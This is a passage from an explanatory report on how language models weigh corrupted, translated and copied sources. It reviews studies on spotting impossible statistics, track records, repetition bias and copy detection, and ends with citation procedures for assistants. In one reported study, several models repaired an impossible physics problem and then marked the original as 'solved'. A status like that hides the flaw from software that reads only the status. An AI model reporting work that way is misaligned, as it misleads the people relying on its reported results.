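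For the last pair of scores, the researchers counted a probe that was consistently wrong on a new scenario as successful separation, because reversing its answers would make it right. This happened whenever they moved a probe between the disease and customer retention scenarios. The models therefore don't seem to have a general signal for "impossible", even when they read a claim alone. A probe trained and tested only on customer retention still scored 0.995 in OLMo when other sources were present, so the information doesn't vanish in that setting. The results suggest that these models register particular oddities in the numbers but don't turn them into a common judgement that a statistic is invalid.

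### Asking the models to check

Pradhan and Goley tried to remedy this by telling the model to check its sources, and tested three instructions. The first told the model to think critically about all sources, and had almost no effect. The second told it to verify that each source's statistics were consistent and to flag any that weren't. The third was a checklist that named the kinds of flaw in the experiment, such as figures too precise for the sample size, and told the model to give less weight to any source that failed.

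The researchers concluded that none of these produced selective discounting, which means trusting faulty evidence less while trusting sound evidence as much as before. Instead, they found blanket scepticism, or less trust in all evidence. This is a fair description of the effect of the second instruction, which lowered Sonnet 4.5's score by 0.15 for impossible statistics and 0.17 for valid ones. The scores of OLMo and GPT-5.4 also fell by about as much for valid statistics as for impossible ones. Only Opus 4.5 was clearly selective, with a fall of 0.24 for impossible statistics and 0.05 for valid ones.

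The results of the checklist are more mixed. The table gives the index before and after.

| Model | Impossible, no checklist | Impossible, checklist | Valid, no checklist | Valid, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
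| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

The gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models. GPT-5.4 came close to discounting only the impossible statistics, as its trust fell a lot for those and only a little for valid ones. Opus and Sonnet also lost a lot of trust in valid statistics, while Qwen and OLMo trusted impossible ones more than before. Even the partial successes required someone to know in advance what kind of flaw to look for, and the user of an ordinary web page rarely knows this.

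### Swapping two sources' track records

Spotting an impossible statistic takes some expertise. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, avoided that difficulty by stating each source's track record. They wrote 500 fictional scenarios and gave them to 13 models. In one, a trusted record shows which cabinet held a binder at 10:00. Two sources later disagree about whether it is in the upper or lower cabinet, and the model has to say which location has better support at 14:00.

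In the main test, one source's earlier reports were right in seven cases out of eight and the other's in four out of eight. The researchers then swapped the two histories and left everything else unchanged. If A is the first source's answer and B is the second's, the effect of the swap is

effect = P(model chooses B | second source has the better record) − P(model chooses B | first source has the better record)

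A model that always sided with the better source would score 100 percentage points, and one that ignored the histories would score 0.

Suppose the two locations are equally likely at first and the histories reflect the sources' true reliability. A source that is right half the time between two options provides no information. The better source's report is seven times as likely if it is true as if it is false (a likelihood ratio of 7/8 ÷ 1/8). The odds are therefore 7 to 1 in favour of the location it reports, and a good reader should change locations whenever the histories are swapped. However, Zhang and colleagues treat neither answer as correct, and a reader who strongly trusted the 10:00 record could reasonably choose the same location both times.

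In a separate request, the researchers asked each model which source had the better record. The next table covers the eight models that answered almost perfectly, and it uses the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. Every column after the first shows how much the models' choices changed, in percentage points.

| Model | Identified the better source | Swapped histories | Complete or partial identifier | Separate or shared original record | Order of the text |
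|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 4.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 7.1 | 26.9 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 12.0 | 18.3 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 8.7 | 55.0 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 9.2 | 70.2 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 | 1.4 | 5.2 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 2.5 | 8.7 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 8.2 |

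GPT-6 Sol switched sides every time and Qwen3.8-27B never did, although both could identify the better source. The order of the information affected Qwen3.5-27B's answers far more than either source's record did. This result barely changed when Zhang and colleagues counted only the scenarios in which the model had correctly identified the better source both times, so misreading the records doesn't explain it.

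The models understood the histories less fully than these scores suggest. When both sources had been right seven times out of eight, GPT-5.4 called their records equal only 4.3% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so only 31.7% of the time.

The column on original records shows how strongly models respond to independence. Two agreeing reports deserve more weight if each goes back to its own observation than if both pass on the same one. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 responded strongly to this difference, and GPT-6 Sol hardly at all. In another test, the researchers replaced a shared record with a separate one while keeping the number of messages and messengers constant. This moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42.3 points and Qwen3.5-27B's by 58.7. The weight a model gives to independence therefore depends on how the reports are arranged.

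### A record with part of the name missing

The column on identifiers is the closest that either study comes to damaged text. In half of these scenarios, the record behind a report shows the full identifier of the thing it describes. In the other half, part of the identifier is missing, but the reported value is still readable. For example, a copy of a document hides the end of a case number, or an audio clip cuts off partway through a spoken identifier. Similarly, when a scanner mangles the name of a person or place but leaves a figure clear, the reader can't be sure what the figure refers to.

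The missing part changed the models' choices by only 0.8 to 15.1 points, even though most of the models could detect that it was missing. When Zhang and colleagues asked which original record each message came from and whether its identifying information was complete, seven of the eight models in the table answered at least 97% of the questions correctly. The detailed results omit the eighth, Kimi-K2.6.

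A small effect isn't necessarily a mistake, because the models could only choose between two answers. Suppose a model is 90% confident in a reported value when the identifier is complete and 60% confident when it isn't. It has discounted the damaged record heavily, but its choice is the same both times, so the test shows no effect. The right discount is also unclear, because the scenarios don't include the number of other items whose identifiers start the same way. If only one binder matches the visible part of the identifier, the missing characters hardly matter.

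### Restating the facts and adding a principle

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether changing the prompt could make three Qwen models use the information they already had. They added different text just before the question and again measured the effect of swapping the histories, this time on all 500 scenarios. The figures are in percentage points.

| Text added before the question | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
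|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Relevant facts restated as prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Same facts organised by source | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Organised facts and a weighting principle | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The principle was an instruction to consider each source's track record, the quality of the current evidence, the independence of the reports and the time of the events, and not to count repeated reports from the same evidence as extra support. Adding it to the organised facts raised the effect by 39.2 points in Qwen3.5-27B and 47.2 points in Qwen3.6-27B. The smallest model still ignored the histories, but the principle made it respond more to independent evidence.

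The two larger models also became more responsive to missing identifiers. The effect rose from 2.8 to 16.0 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 2.0 to 14.0 in Qwen3.6-27B, and more than half of the rise came before the researchers added the principle. Every model still correctly answered all the questions that a trusted record settled. But adding the principle made Qwen3.5-27B less responsive to when events had happened than it was with the organised facts alone.

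This result differs from Pradhan and Goley's finding that prompts lower trust across the board. Blanket scepticism can't produce a larger swap effect, because a model that trusted both sources equally little would have no reason to switch sides. The principle must have made the two larger models distinguish between the sources. The results probably differ because Zhang and colleagues stated each source's weakness in the prompt, whereas Pradhan and Goley left the model to find it. An instruction about weighing evidence seems to help when the prompt states the relevant facts. There is much less evidence that it helps a model find a fault by itself.

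### Other tasks and newer models

Models can also notice an error and still not discount it in tasks where they can check the answer themselves. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave twelve models candidate answers to problems in eight fields, presented as if from a calculator, a search tool or a user, and separately asked the models whether each candidate was valid. On logic problems, the models adopted 93% to 100% of the candidates they had correctly rejected when asked. On some science problems, the figure reached 99.4%.

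Kawada and Kellis also measured how much a model's existing beliefs count once it sees outside evidence. In Bayes' theorem, the prior odds have their full effect. In their model of what language models actually do, the prior odds are raised to a power *w*:

posterior odds = (prior odds)ʷ × effect of the evidence

A Bayesian reader gives its existing beliefs a weight of *w* = 1. On arithmetic problems, the nine models measured had weights between 0.20 and 0.65, so they relied too little on what they already believed.

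A similar weakness would matter a great deal for damaged figures, because background knowledge is often the only clue that something is wrong. In the earlier example, a bridge repair was mistranslated as costing "$12,375 million". The prior odds that it cost about $12 million rather than $12 billion were 1,000 to 1, and the printed text cut them tenfold to 100 to 1. If *w* is 0.4, the prior odds shrink to about 16 to 1, and the same tenfold cut leaves final odds of 1.6 to 1. Such a model would be almost undecided about a plainly absurd cost. This only illustrates how large the effect could be, because the weights come from arithmetic rather than news.

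Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, found a related pattern when passages contradicted one another. The conflict was detectable in the activations of the two open models they examined, yet models tended to favour whichever passage came first. When one passage contained misinformation, GPT-5, the best of the seven models tested, was right only 61.5% of the time.

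Most of these models are no longer the latest. The newest model Pradhan and Goley tested was GPT-5.4, and their Claude models were all from the 4.5 generation. Zhang and colleagues included GPT-6 Sol, whose perfect score on swapped histories suggests that some newer models act on a stated track record. But Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.0, lower than two earlier Qwen models of the same size, so newer versions don't always do better.

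*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested more recent models on a different task. Each of its 30 mechanics problems had a valid version and a physically impossible one, and the models had to give a status of "solved" or "cannot solve". Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra rejected all 30 impossible versions. Three other recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, together failed to reject 12 out of 90. In 11 of those 12 replies, the model pointed out what was wrong, solved a repaired version of the problem, and marked the original as solved. Software that reads only the status would miss the warning in these replies.

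Changing the form of the answer sometimes worked better than Pradhan and Goley's instructions. Yang and Wang replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked the model to name the defect. Opus 5 then rejected all 30 impossible problems, up from 12, and solved all 30 valid ones, up from 28, which is selective discounting or something close to it. Opus 4.8 also rejected all 30 impossible problems, up from 9, but it solved fewer valid ones, 19 instead of 24. Opus 5's improvement may be partly luck, because it had rejected 23, 26 and 29 impossible problems in three earlier runs without the new format.

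### From these tests to damaged pages

Neither of the two main studies used a scanned, translated or spun page, so applying their results to such pages is an inference. The statistics that Pradhan and Goley used look deliberately invented, which is a reason to distrust the analyst. An impossible number on a scanned page is more often an accident, and in that case a model should distrust the number but not the rest of the page.

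A copy of Pradhan and Goley's own paper has accidental damage of this kind. In its table of results for the three instructions, the negative changes have lost their minus signs and decimal points, so a fall of 0.24 appears as "24". The index normally lies between 0 and 1, so 24 can't be right. The positive changes are intact, and Pradhan and Goley write in the text that trust fell, so a reader can work out the correct values. It would be a mistake to dismiss the study because of the damaged entries or to report a change of 24.

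The models' reliance on how professional a text sounds seems likely to carry over to corrupted and machine-translated sources. Machine translation of an official report usually keeps its formal tone and its description of methods, while crude spinning ruins the tone but leaves most of the digits intact. A model that judged by tone would therefore trust the translated figures too much and the spun ones too little.

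Zhang and colleagues' missing identifiers are a better match for damaged text, but they are easier to detect than damage on a real page because the prompts state that part of the identifier is missing. A page that turns "Whitlow" into "Uitlou" has no such notice, and it gives a wrong name instead of an incomplete one. A model first has to detect the damage, and the studies of machine-translated text suggest that it often won't. On average, models therefore probably reduce the weight of a source with a mangled name by less than these tests found, unless they treat real damage more severely than a described gap.

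Their interventions suggest that plainly stating the damage could help. For example, a note that software translated the page from Russian and may have changed its names and figures would give the model the relevant facts, as the restated histories did. But Pradhan and Goley's results give some reason for doubt. Many of their messages disclosed a conflict of interest or a past failure, for example that an advertising platform had used the same method to produce inflated figures before. These disclosures changed the index by only 0.018 on average. Larger effects may have cancelled out, because the average combines disclosures about the analyst with disclosures about the other sources, which ought to push the index in opposite directions.

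## When do several copies count as one source?

Several pages count as one source for a claim if the claim on every page comes from the same original. Copies can still help a reader work out what was in the original, as long as they don't all share the same errors, but they can't show that the original was right. To count sources properly, a reader has to know each copy's evidence lineage, the path from an original observation or text to that copy.

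Textual criticism is the study of how to reconstruct an author's wording from surviving copies. For example, no manuscript in Cicero's own hand survives, and the medieval copies of his works disagree with one another. Editors try to work out which manuscript each scribe copied from, rather than simply adopting the wording that most copies contain. They draw these relationships as a family tree called a stemma.

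Suppose scribes copied manuscripts B, C and D from manuscript A and had no other manuscript to consult. If A survives, the copies add nothing, because wherever they differ from A, a scribe either made a mistake or guessed. If A is lost and the three scribes worked separately, comparing all three copies can recover A's text. Where B has a slip, C and D will usually both have A's word, because separate scribes rarely make the same mistake in the same place. The comparison can't remove mistakes that A contained.

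The same reasoning applies to web pages. A hundred reposts of a ministry's press release add nothing if the original is still online. But if a Korean newspaper has deleted an article, two separate English translations of it are worth comparing.

### Two translations of one article

In the earlier example, a figure has ten equally likely values, the source is right with probability 0.95, and a translation keeps the figure with probability 0.8. If one translation gives 7, the true value is 7 with probability 0.76. Suppose a second system separately translates the same article and also gives 7.

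1. If the article said 7, both translations show 7 with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.
2. If the article gave another value, each translation shows 7 only by mistake, with probability 0.2 ÷ 9. Both do so with probability (0.2 ÷ 9)², or about 0.0005. There are nine other values, which makes 0.0044 in total.
3. The article therefore said 7 with probability 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.0044) = 0.993.
4. The article is right 95% of the time, so the true value is 7 with probability 0.993 × 0.95 = 0.943.

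Further translations that agree bring the probability closer to 0.95 but never above it, because they only show what the article said.

If the second page is instead an exact repost of the first translation, it shows a 7 whenever the first does, whatever the article said. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability stays at 0.76 however many reposts there are.

| Evidence that the figure is 7 | Probability |
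|---|---|
| One translation | 0.76 |
| One translation and any number of reposts | 0.76 |
| Two separate translations of one article | 0.943 |
| Three separate translations of one article | 0.9498 |
| A clean copy of the article | 0.95 |
| Translations of two articles with independent authors | 0.989 |

The last row comes from squaring the likelihood ratio for one translation, 28.7. Squaring it for two translations of the same article would be a mistake, because both would repeat any error the author made.

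Separate copies are also useful when they disagree. If one translation gives 7 and another gives 3, each value has a probability of 0.43. A third separate translation that gives 7 raises the probability of 7 to 0.92. If the third page reposts the first translation instead, the probability stays at 0.43, even though two of the three pages give 7 in both cases.

A reader often can't tell whether a second page is a repost or a separate translation. Suppose the two are equally likely at first. Reposts always agree, while separate translations agree only 64% of the time, so if the pages agree, the chance of a repost rises to 61%. The probability that the figure is 7 is then 0.83, between the values for a certain repost and a certain separate translation.

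Separate translations also count as separate sources only if their errors are independent. If three systems all misread the decimal comma in the German "85,619 Stunden" as a thousands separator, their agreement would be very little evidence that the figure is right.

### When copies outvote the truth

Counting copies as separate sources can make a majority vote less accurate. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) gives an example in which three sources independently list where five researchers work, and only one source is right about all of them. A majority vote gets four researchers right and ties on the fifth. When two more sites copy the least accurate list, one of them with a single change, the vote gets three of the five wrong.

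Language models are vulnerable to the same problem. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables about fictional people, places and organisations. The tables disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two values. The researchers measured how much an answer's probability changed when they named the sources:

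preference = P(answer | sources named) − P(answer | sources not named)

The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts. The researchers then tested a government agency against social media in three ways.

| Support for the social media version | Average change in preference, in points | Version the models favoured |
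|---|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.9 | Social media |
| The same two accounts, named above one table | 6.2 | Government |
| One account, with its table shown twice | 30.0 | Social media |

The models responded mainly to how often the text appeared. Repeating the table had nearly the full effect even without a second account, but naming a second account had little effect unless the table appeared again. A careful reader would give the repeated table no extra weight, but would give the second account some weight if it seemed independent.

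Telling models to assess the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition weakened its effect, but usually not enough to restore the original order of preference. Schuster and colleagues got better results by training a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to answer prompts with a repeated table as its original version had answered them without the repetition. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%, while the model kept at least 72.5% of its original preferences between sources.

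These models were from 2024 and early 2025 and had to answer without reasoning first. The repeated tables were also exact copies, which ordinary software could have removed.

### Paraphrases as extra witnesses

In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) tested reworded copies, which are closer to spun pages. The GroupQA dataset contains 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 web documents that support one side or the other. On 200 of the questions, Naphade gave models evidence against their initial answer, either as a series of different documents or as a series of another language model's paraphrases of one document.

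| Model | Changed its answer, different documents | Changed its answer, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

In cases where a model changed its answer, it took more paraphrases (1.7 to 2.2 on average) than different documents (1.3 to 1.5). For Llama, different documents were more persuasive when there were only one or two, but paraphrases became more persuasive as the number grew.

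The comparison may somewhat exaggerate the advantage of paraphrases. The dataset has fewer than five documents per side on average, so different documents could run out before paraphrases did. A language model's paraphrase may also be clearer than a paragraph from a web page. Even so, the paraphrases contained only one document's evidence, so those after the first should not have swayed a good reader any further.

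Repetition mattered less when the prompt began with one document on each side. In that setting, different documents influenced Llama more than paraphrases did, though paraphrases still had more influence in some tests of smaller models. An assistant that retrieves opposing pages might therefore be harder to sway with copies.

Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) compared copies with separate sources more directly in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*. Each prompt began with two passages against a claim and one for it, or the reverse. They then added either three copies of the lone passage or three passages from other sources that agreed with it. The table shows how much more often the models chose that side, in percentage points, for two datasets.

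| Model | Annotated evidence, copies | Annotated evidence, other sources | Web pages, copies | Web pages, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.8 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.3 | 48.3 | 34.1 | 42.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 14.1 | 14.9 | 9.2 | 9.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.0 | 60.9 | 37.1 | 53.4 |

Exact copies had between 70% and 96% of the effect of additional sources. Labelling the copies as coming from the same unit and telling the model to count each unit once reduced their effect by at most 10.6 points, and slightly increased it in three of the eight cases. These are small models. Zhang, Jiang and Lu found that some larger ones do respond when the prompt says that sources share an origin.

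Repetition doesn't always mislead. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ross and colleagues that used fictional questions and no hostile content. In that study, duplicates and paraphrases barely improved accuracy, while varied documents improved it a lot.

### Grouping records before the model reads them

Because instructions worked poorly, Liu and colleagues propose changing what the model receives. Their method has four steps:

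1. Another system decides which retrieved records got their evidence for the claim from the same origin, and puts those records in one group.
2. The software removes exact duplicates within each group.
3. It joins the remaining passages into a single record, so that different details from the same origin survive.
4. It gives the model one record per group, with a limit on how much each can contribute.

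Whether two documents count as one source depends on the claim. Suppose a local newspaper takes the cost of the Marsh Street bridge repairs from a county press release but interviews residents itself. The article and the press release count as one source for the cost, but as separate sources for what residents think.

The method represents the evidence as a sum over groups:

E = Σ a(distinct passages in the group)

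The function *a* turns a group's passages into a contribution of at most a fixed size, *B*. An exact copy doesn't change the group's set of distinct passages, so E stays the same. A new passage from the same origin can change the group's contribution but can't create another one. This guarantee covers the material given to the model, not how the model responds to it.

To test how much the boundaries between records matter, the researchers kept the same 160 words in the same order and changed only how they divided them. Presenting one document as four records raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 points. Merging passages from four sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. The additional headers and labels caused some of these effects. When both versions had six slots and exactly the same length, the effects shrank to between 0.6 and 13.3 points. All 16 effects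 were in the expected direction, but only 12 were clearly different from zero.

The results were less consistent in a test with invented products. The researchers took four texts that restated one marketing brief in different styles and presented them as either one record or four. Using four records instead of one increased the brief's influence on three models by 10 to 27 points but reduced it on Mistral-7B by 4. With four independent sources, Qwen3-8B's result changed from +41 to −50 points when the researchers reversed the order of the records. Grouping copies into one record can stop them from counting as extra records, but it doesn't make these models weigh the records sensibly.

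Two translations of one article are rarely exact duplicates, so the combined record could contain both "$12.375 million" and "$12,375 million". For damaged pages, the second step should therefore also keep both versions, label them as translations of one article, and count the article once. Discarding either version would make it impossible to correct errors by comparing the two.

### Recognising reworded copies

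Liu and colleagues supplied the groups in their main experiments, but finding the groups is the difficult part in practice. They tested three methods on the product texts. Exact hashing gives identical texts the same fingerprint, and MinHash estimates how many short word sequences two texts share. Neither found any of the groups of reworded texts. The third method, comparing sentence embeddings, found every group without grouping any independent sources together.

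That perfect score is unlikely to carry over to the web. The reworded texts all repeated the same three facts, while the independent ones covered different matters, such as laboratory results and repair data. Two reporters at the same council meeting would write independent articles with much the same content, and a comparison of embeddings could easily misclassify them as copies.

Embeddings can also match text across languages, as in the collection of translated sentences that Thompson and colleagues used. A system could use embeddings to find possible copies, then compare details that independent authors would be unlikely to share, such as the order of minor facts or an odd choice of quotation. Digits are a good clue in spun text because spinning mostly leaves them unchanged. None of these studies tested such a system on spun or translated pages.

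No software can always determine from text alone whether one source copied another. Two sites might both give the cost as $12.375 million because each asked the county engineer, or because one copied the other. If the text is identical either way, only outside information such as links, agency credits or publication records can show which happened. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this point.

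### What shared errors show

Textual critics use shared errors to work out which manuscripts descend from which. In 1489, the Florentine scholar Angelo Poliziano described a manuscript of Cicero's letters in which a binder had put pages in the wrong order. Other manuscripts had the text in the same wrong order, so he concluded that they descended from that one.

The ten-value example shows why errors are so useful. Suppose a clean copy proves that an article said 7, and two translated pages both say 3. If one page is a repost, a single mistake explains both. If they are separate translations, the same mistake happened twice. With *e* as the chance that a separate translation shows a given value, the likelihood ratio for copying is

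e ÷ e² = 1 ÷ e

The ratio is 45 for the wrong value, where *e* is 0.2 ÷ 9, but only 1.25 for the correct value, where *e* is 0.8. If nearly every system makes a particular mistake, as with the German decimal comma, the ratio is close to 1 and sharing that mistake is almost no evidence of a common source.

Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Scaling up Copy Detection*, use the same idea to find copying in databases. In their example, ten sources list the capitals of five US states. Two of the sources agree on three wrong capitals and one right one, which lowers the probability that they are independent from a starting value of 0.8 to 0.00004. Another pair agrees on four right capitals, which lowers the probability only from 0.8 to 0.79.

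The method depends on knowing which answers are wrong, and copying can hide that. Li and colleagues therefore estimate the true answers, the accuracy of each source and the copying between sources in turn, and repeat until the results settle. In the first round, copied mistakes lead to a probability of 0.84 that New York City is the capital of New York State, against 0.07 for Albany. By the fifth round, Albany has 0.94 and New York City 0.02.

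Shared errors don't show who copied from whom. Berti-Equille and colleagues suggest comparing each source's accuracy on the shared entries with its accuracy on the rest. If one source is much less accurate on the shared entries, it probably copied them. *Data Fusion* (2015) also counts it as copying when two sources took the same data from a third, directly or through others.

The absence of shared errors is also weak evidence of independence. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that sites copying from a good source have few mistakes to share. Conversely, sites can make the same mistakes without copying if they use similar rules to extract data.

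Language models are another common cause of shared mistakes. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) found that particular models repeatedly invent the same people, whose names then appear as authors on web pages and academic papers. The study counted 1,655 records with such authors on Zenodo, a research repository, from one 60-day burst of automated uploads. Two papers credited to the same nonexistent researcher may therefore come from the same model, even if neither copied the other. According to 404 Media's *The AI Ghosts Contaminating Academic Publishing*, the name Elena Vasquez was especially common in text by Claude Sonnet 4, but such names may become less reliable clues to which model wrote a text as other models train on pages containing them.

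A shared tortured phrase also doesn't prove that two papers were copied from the same original. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) describes how paper mills, companies that sell fake research papers, copy existing papers and run them through paraphrasing tools. The same tool could put "herbal language processing" into copies of two different originals.

### The case of "vegetative electron microscopy"

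"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a nonsense phrase found in about two dozen scientific papers. The usual term is "scanning electron microscopy", which means imaging a surface with a beam of electrons. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that a Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a paper on ibuprofen in wastewater and posted a comment about it in November 2022. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates research fraud, searched for it and found several more papers, most with authors from Iran.

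Springer Nature retracted the ibuprofen paper in 2024, citing concerns about a group of articles, including compromised peer review and nonstandard phrases. MDPI corrected another paper to read "scanning electron microscopy". Elsevier at first defended a 2024 cellulose paper whose senior author was an editor at the journal. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the editor-in-chief considered the phrase short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Magazinov objected that the paper was about cellulose made by bacteria, which is not a vegetative structure. Elsevier later issued a correction, according to *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025).

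One of two explanations for where the phrase came from is a scanning error, which Magazinov suggested. In a 1959 article printed in two columns, "vegetative" on the left sits directly opposite "electron microscopy" on the right, so software that reads straight across the page joins them. Snoswell and colleagues show excerpts from two 1950s papers in *Bacteriological Reviews* where this happens. The excerpts confirm the layout, but the idea that the error spread from there into modern papers is conjecture.

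The other explanation is a mistranslation from Persian. The words for "scanning" (روبشی) and "vegetative" (رویشی) differ only in the third letter, which has one dot below it in the first word and two in the second. Snoswell and colleagues found the phrase in English captions and abstracts of Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, and think a translation error is the likely cause. MDPI's correction fits this explanation, since it restored the word "scanning". A reader commenting at Retraction Watch pointed to a 2020 Iranian paper that has the phrase in the abstract on its web page but not in the PDF. This explanation accounts for the early papers better than the scan does, but it also remains unproved, since nobody seems to have published the authors' drafts or translation records.

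Snoswell and colleagues also tested whether language models had learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". They gave models passages from the 1950s papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. It also persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers identified Common Crawl, a web archive, as the most likely source.

Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* overstates this work by describing it as having "seemingly proven" Magazinov's theory. The tests are good evidence that GPT-3 learned the phrase from badly scanned text. They don't show that any author got it from a model, and GPT-3 came out in 2020, too late to have supplied the papers of 2017 and 2019. Later papers could have taken the phrase from a model, another mistranslation or one another. The large share of Iranian authors suggests translation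 or a common paper mill, because authors anywhere could have used the models.

If both explanations are partly right, the same strange phrase arose twice, once from a column break and once from a dot. So even a very odd shared error doesn't prove for certain that the texts containing it have a common origin. The number of papers containing the phrase isn't evidence that the technique exists, because none of the proposed origins involves anyone using it.

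A model's familiarity with the phrase shouldn't count as confirmation, because the model may have learned it from the same scan. It is unclear how likely current models are to make this mistake. The tests used passages from the original papers, which would prompt a model to repeat text it had memorised. There seems to be no published test of the phrase on models from 2026.

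## What may an assistant repeat, quote and cite from a damaged page?

An assistant can usually repeat the gist of a damaged page and link to it. It should state a name, number or date from the page as fact only after confirming it elsewhere, or after finding strong evidence on the page for one reading. It should put quotation marks only around words it has good reason to believe the speaker used.

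No published study seems to compare ways of handling damaged pages, so these rules are based on the earlier arithmetic and on experiments with ordinary pages.

### Discard, discount or repair

Discarding a damaged page is simple and can't introduce a new error. It works well when there are plenty of other pages. If a dozen clean articles report the cost of a bridge repair, an assistant loses nothing by dropping a spun copy of one of them.

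A policy of discarding damaged pages fails when the damaged page is the only source. Suppose an 1894 county newspaper survives only as a bad scan, and someone asks whether the town's old bridge ever collapsed. The date and the number of people hurt are garbled, but the headline and four paragraphs mention the collapse. An assistant that discarded the scan would report finding no record of a collapse. The policy also removes the wrong pages, because an assistant can only discard pages whose damage it notices. It would discard an awkward, automatically reworded page even if the numbers were correct, while keeping a fluent translation that got them wrong.

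Discounting means keeping the page and trusting each detail according to how likely it is to have survived intact. This follows from the Bayesian arithmetic and would give the right answer about the collapsed bridge. In practice, models often discount too little, or discount sound evidence as well. Some tasks also don't allow for partial trust. For example, an agent filling in a payment form has to enter one amount or stop.

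Discounting also goes wrong if an assistant averages figures instead of choosing between them. Suppose a clean page gives the cost of repairs as $12.375 million and a bad translation gives it as $12,375 million. Even if the translation gets only 5% of the weight, the average is about $630 million, which neither page supports. The weights should measure how likely each figure is to be right, and the assistant should report the more likely one.

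Repair means working out what the text originally said. It is safe when only one reading makes sense, as with "govemment" for "government". It can also recover a detail that the other policies would lose. In the earlier calculation, for example, the odds were 100 to 1 that "$12,375 million" for a county bridge meant $12.375 million.

A silent repair can introduce a new error. Suppose an assistant realises that an article has been translated through Russian, where the day comes before the month, and swaps the day and month in every date. In the bridge example, this would turn April 3 back into the correct March 4. But if a better translation system had already converted the date properly, the swap would turn a correct March 4 into April 3. The reader would see a cited date with no sign that the assistant had changed it. In Piryani and colleagues' experiment with scanned text, fewer responses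 contained the correct answer after a model had repaired the passages.

An assistant can avoid most of this danger by giving both the printed wording and its correction. Editors of old texts do the same when they print a conjecture and put the manuscript's wording in a footnote.

A single page may need all three policies. An assistant citing the translated bridge article, for example, should repair the cost figure and say that it has done so, discount the date, and discard the exact wording of the quotation.

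### A procedure for each type of detail

An assistant needs to check only the details that its answer will use. For each of them, it can go through these steps and stop as soon as one settles the matter:

1. Look for the original. A link, a byline or a news agency credit may lead to it. Digits make better search terms than names or street names, which translation often changes.
2. Check the detail against a source with a separate evidence lineage. A repost of the same translation doesn't count.
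3. Paraphrase, and give only as much precision as the evidence supports.
4. Flag any remaining doubt, and say which detail it affects and why.
5. Omit the detail if it is still doubtful and the answer can do without it, or if a mistake could hurt someone.

| Detail | Useful checks | If nothing confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Gist | Whether the page repeats the point, and whether it depends on one word such as "not" | Repeat it and link to the page |
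| Name | The employer's website, and searches for other spellings | Give the person's role instead |
| Number | Totals and percentages on the same page, and the usual size of such figures | Say what is in doubt, such as the decimal point |
| Date | The day of the week, and the order of events | Give only the month or year |
| Quotation | A recording, a transcript or the original article | Paraphrase without quotation marks |

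Small clues can settle a detail without another source. If the translated article also said that the engineer spoke on a Monday, the date would have to be March 4, because April 3, 2019 was a Wednesday.

How an assistant should handle a damaged detail also depends on how the answer uses it. A misspelled surname does little harm in an answer about repair costs, but in an answer about a criminal conviction it may identify an innocent person. In that case, the assistant should leave the name out until it finds a clean copy.

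### Quotations that have been translated back

Readers take words in quotation marks to be the speaker's own. In the constructed news item, round-trip translation turned the engineer's "We can't rule out closing it before winter" into "We do not rule out that we will close it until winter." She didn't say that, and even if the translation had kept her meaning, the wording would be the translation system's.

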